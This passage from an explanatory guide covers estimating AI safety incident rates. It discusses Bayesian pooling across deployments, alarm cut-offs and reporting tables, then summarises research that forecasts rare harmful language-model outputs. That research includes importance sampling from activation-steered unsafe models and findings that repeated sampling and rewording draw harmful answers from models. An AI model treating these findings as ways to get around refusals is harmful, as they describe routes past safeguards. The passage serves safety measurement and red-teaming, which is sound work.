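Even reviewing a fifth of all the products would miss 12 hot spots, because those 12 had at most one incident each. All the deployments here are the same size, so raw rates would rank them in the same order as the model's estimates. The model is useful for setting the cut-off and for comparing products fairly when their sizes differ.

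If Richardson and colleagues' cut-off of 80% were chosen by weighing the harm from each kind of error, it would imply that a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. They regarded caution as a virtue, since a false cancer cluster can alarm a whole district. But in one of their scenarios with many areas of raised risk, lowering the cut-off from 80% to 70% increased the share of those areas detected from 71% to 82%, while false alarms rose from 3% to 6%. A safety team may need only a few hours of reading conversations to deal with a false alarm, which is a reason to use a much lower cut-off when the possible harm is serious.

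### What to publish with an estimate

A pooled rate published alone gives readers no way to tell how much of it came from the product itself. An Australian atlas described in *Mapping the prevalence of cancer risk factors at the small area level* (2023) reports medians, 95% intervals and exceedance probabilities for each area. Richardson and colleagues also advise reporting expected counts and trying several priors. For the companion app, a complete entry could look like this:

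| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raw count and exposure | 3 incidents in 20,000 conversations |
| Raw rate | 15 per 100,000 |
| Pooled rate and 95% interval | 7.1 per 100,000 (2.3 to 14.6) |
| Probability of exceeding 10 per 100,000 | 17% |
| Pooling structure | Six products treated as exchangeable, with a prior worth 2 incidents in 50,000 conversations |
| Result under another structure | 11.6 per 100,000 (3.6 to 21.9) and a 61% probability, if the app may belong to a high-risk group |

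The entry also needs the definition of an incident and the dates covered. The raw count and exposure matter most to other analysts, who can use them to fit their own models. If an analyst had only the pooled rate of 7.1 and treated it as raw data, pooling it again would reduce it to 4.9. A regulator that combined pooled figures from several companies could make this mistake.

### Events that no deployment has recorded

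Pooling helps least with an event that has never happened in any cell, such as a chatbot giving a user working instructions for a chemical weapon. If none of the six deployments' 6.2 million conversations contained such an event, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 2.1 million conversations for a rate shared by all six. This limit mostly describes consumer chat, which supplied 80% of the conversations.

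An estimate below the upper limit comes mostly from the prior. If the developer assumes one shared rate with a prior mean of 1 per 100,000, using a = 1 and b = 1, the estimate after no events is 1/63.45, or 0.016 per 100,000. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.1, the prior mean is the same but the estimate is 0.0016 per 100,000, and the data cannot show which estimate is better.

Some researchers instead estimate the chance of a rare output from the language model itself. A query that almost always gets a safe answer can still have a small probability of getting a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this probability for each query in a test set and extrapolates from the ten highest values to the worst query in a much larger set. The extrapolation assumes that −log(probability) for the worst queries follows a power law in the number of queries.

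For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a harmful-output probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent fell by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, so the worst query in 100,000 would have a harmful-output probability of about 1.7%.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. The method assumes that the test queries resemble those in real use and that the test set is large enough to reach the extreme tail. The researchers extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. Most of their misuse tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword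 rather than the probability of any harmful answer.

Measuring a small probability for even one query can take thousands of samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample from that version, and give each harmful response a weight:

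weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful responses 10% of the time, and each of those responses is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. In 500 samples, about 50 would be harmful, and the estimate would be 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful. In the researchers' tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

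Angell and colleagues also showed that testing each request only once can miss most of the requests that can produce a harmful answer. When they took one response from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they took 10,000 responses to each, 74% produced at least one.

Their method needs access to the model's weights, a reliable automatic judge of harm and a fixed set of queries. The fixed set is the hardest of these to reconcile with real use, where wording varies. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an attempt to estimate such probabilities from a model's internal structure, without first finding any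 harmful output. This approach would also need a detector for catastrophic outputs, and it had not outperformed importance sampling in the paper's experiments.

To turn any of these probabilities into an incident rate, the developer must know how often users send such queries. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a dangerous request and the average chance of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, the rate is one per billion conversations. The developer could use that figure as the prior mean for an event it has never recorded, keeping the prior wide because a change in how users word their requests could multiply the rate many times.
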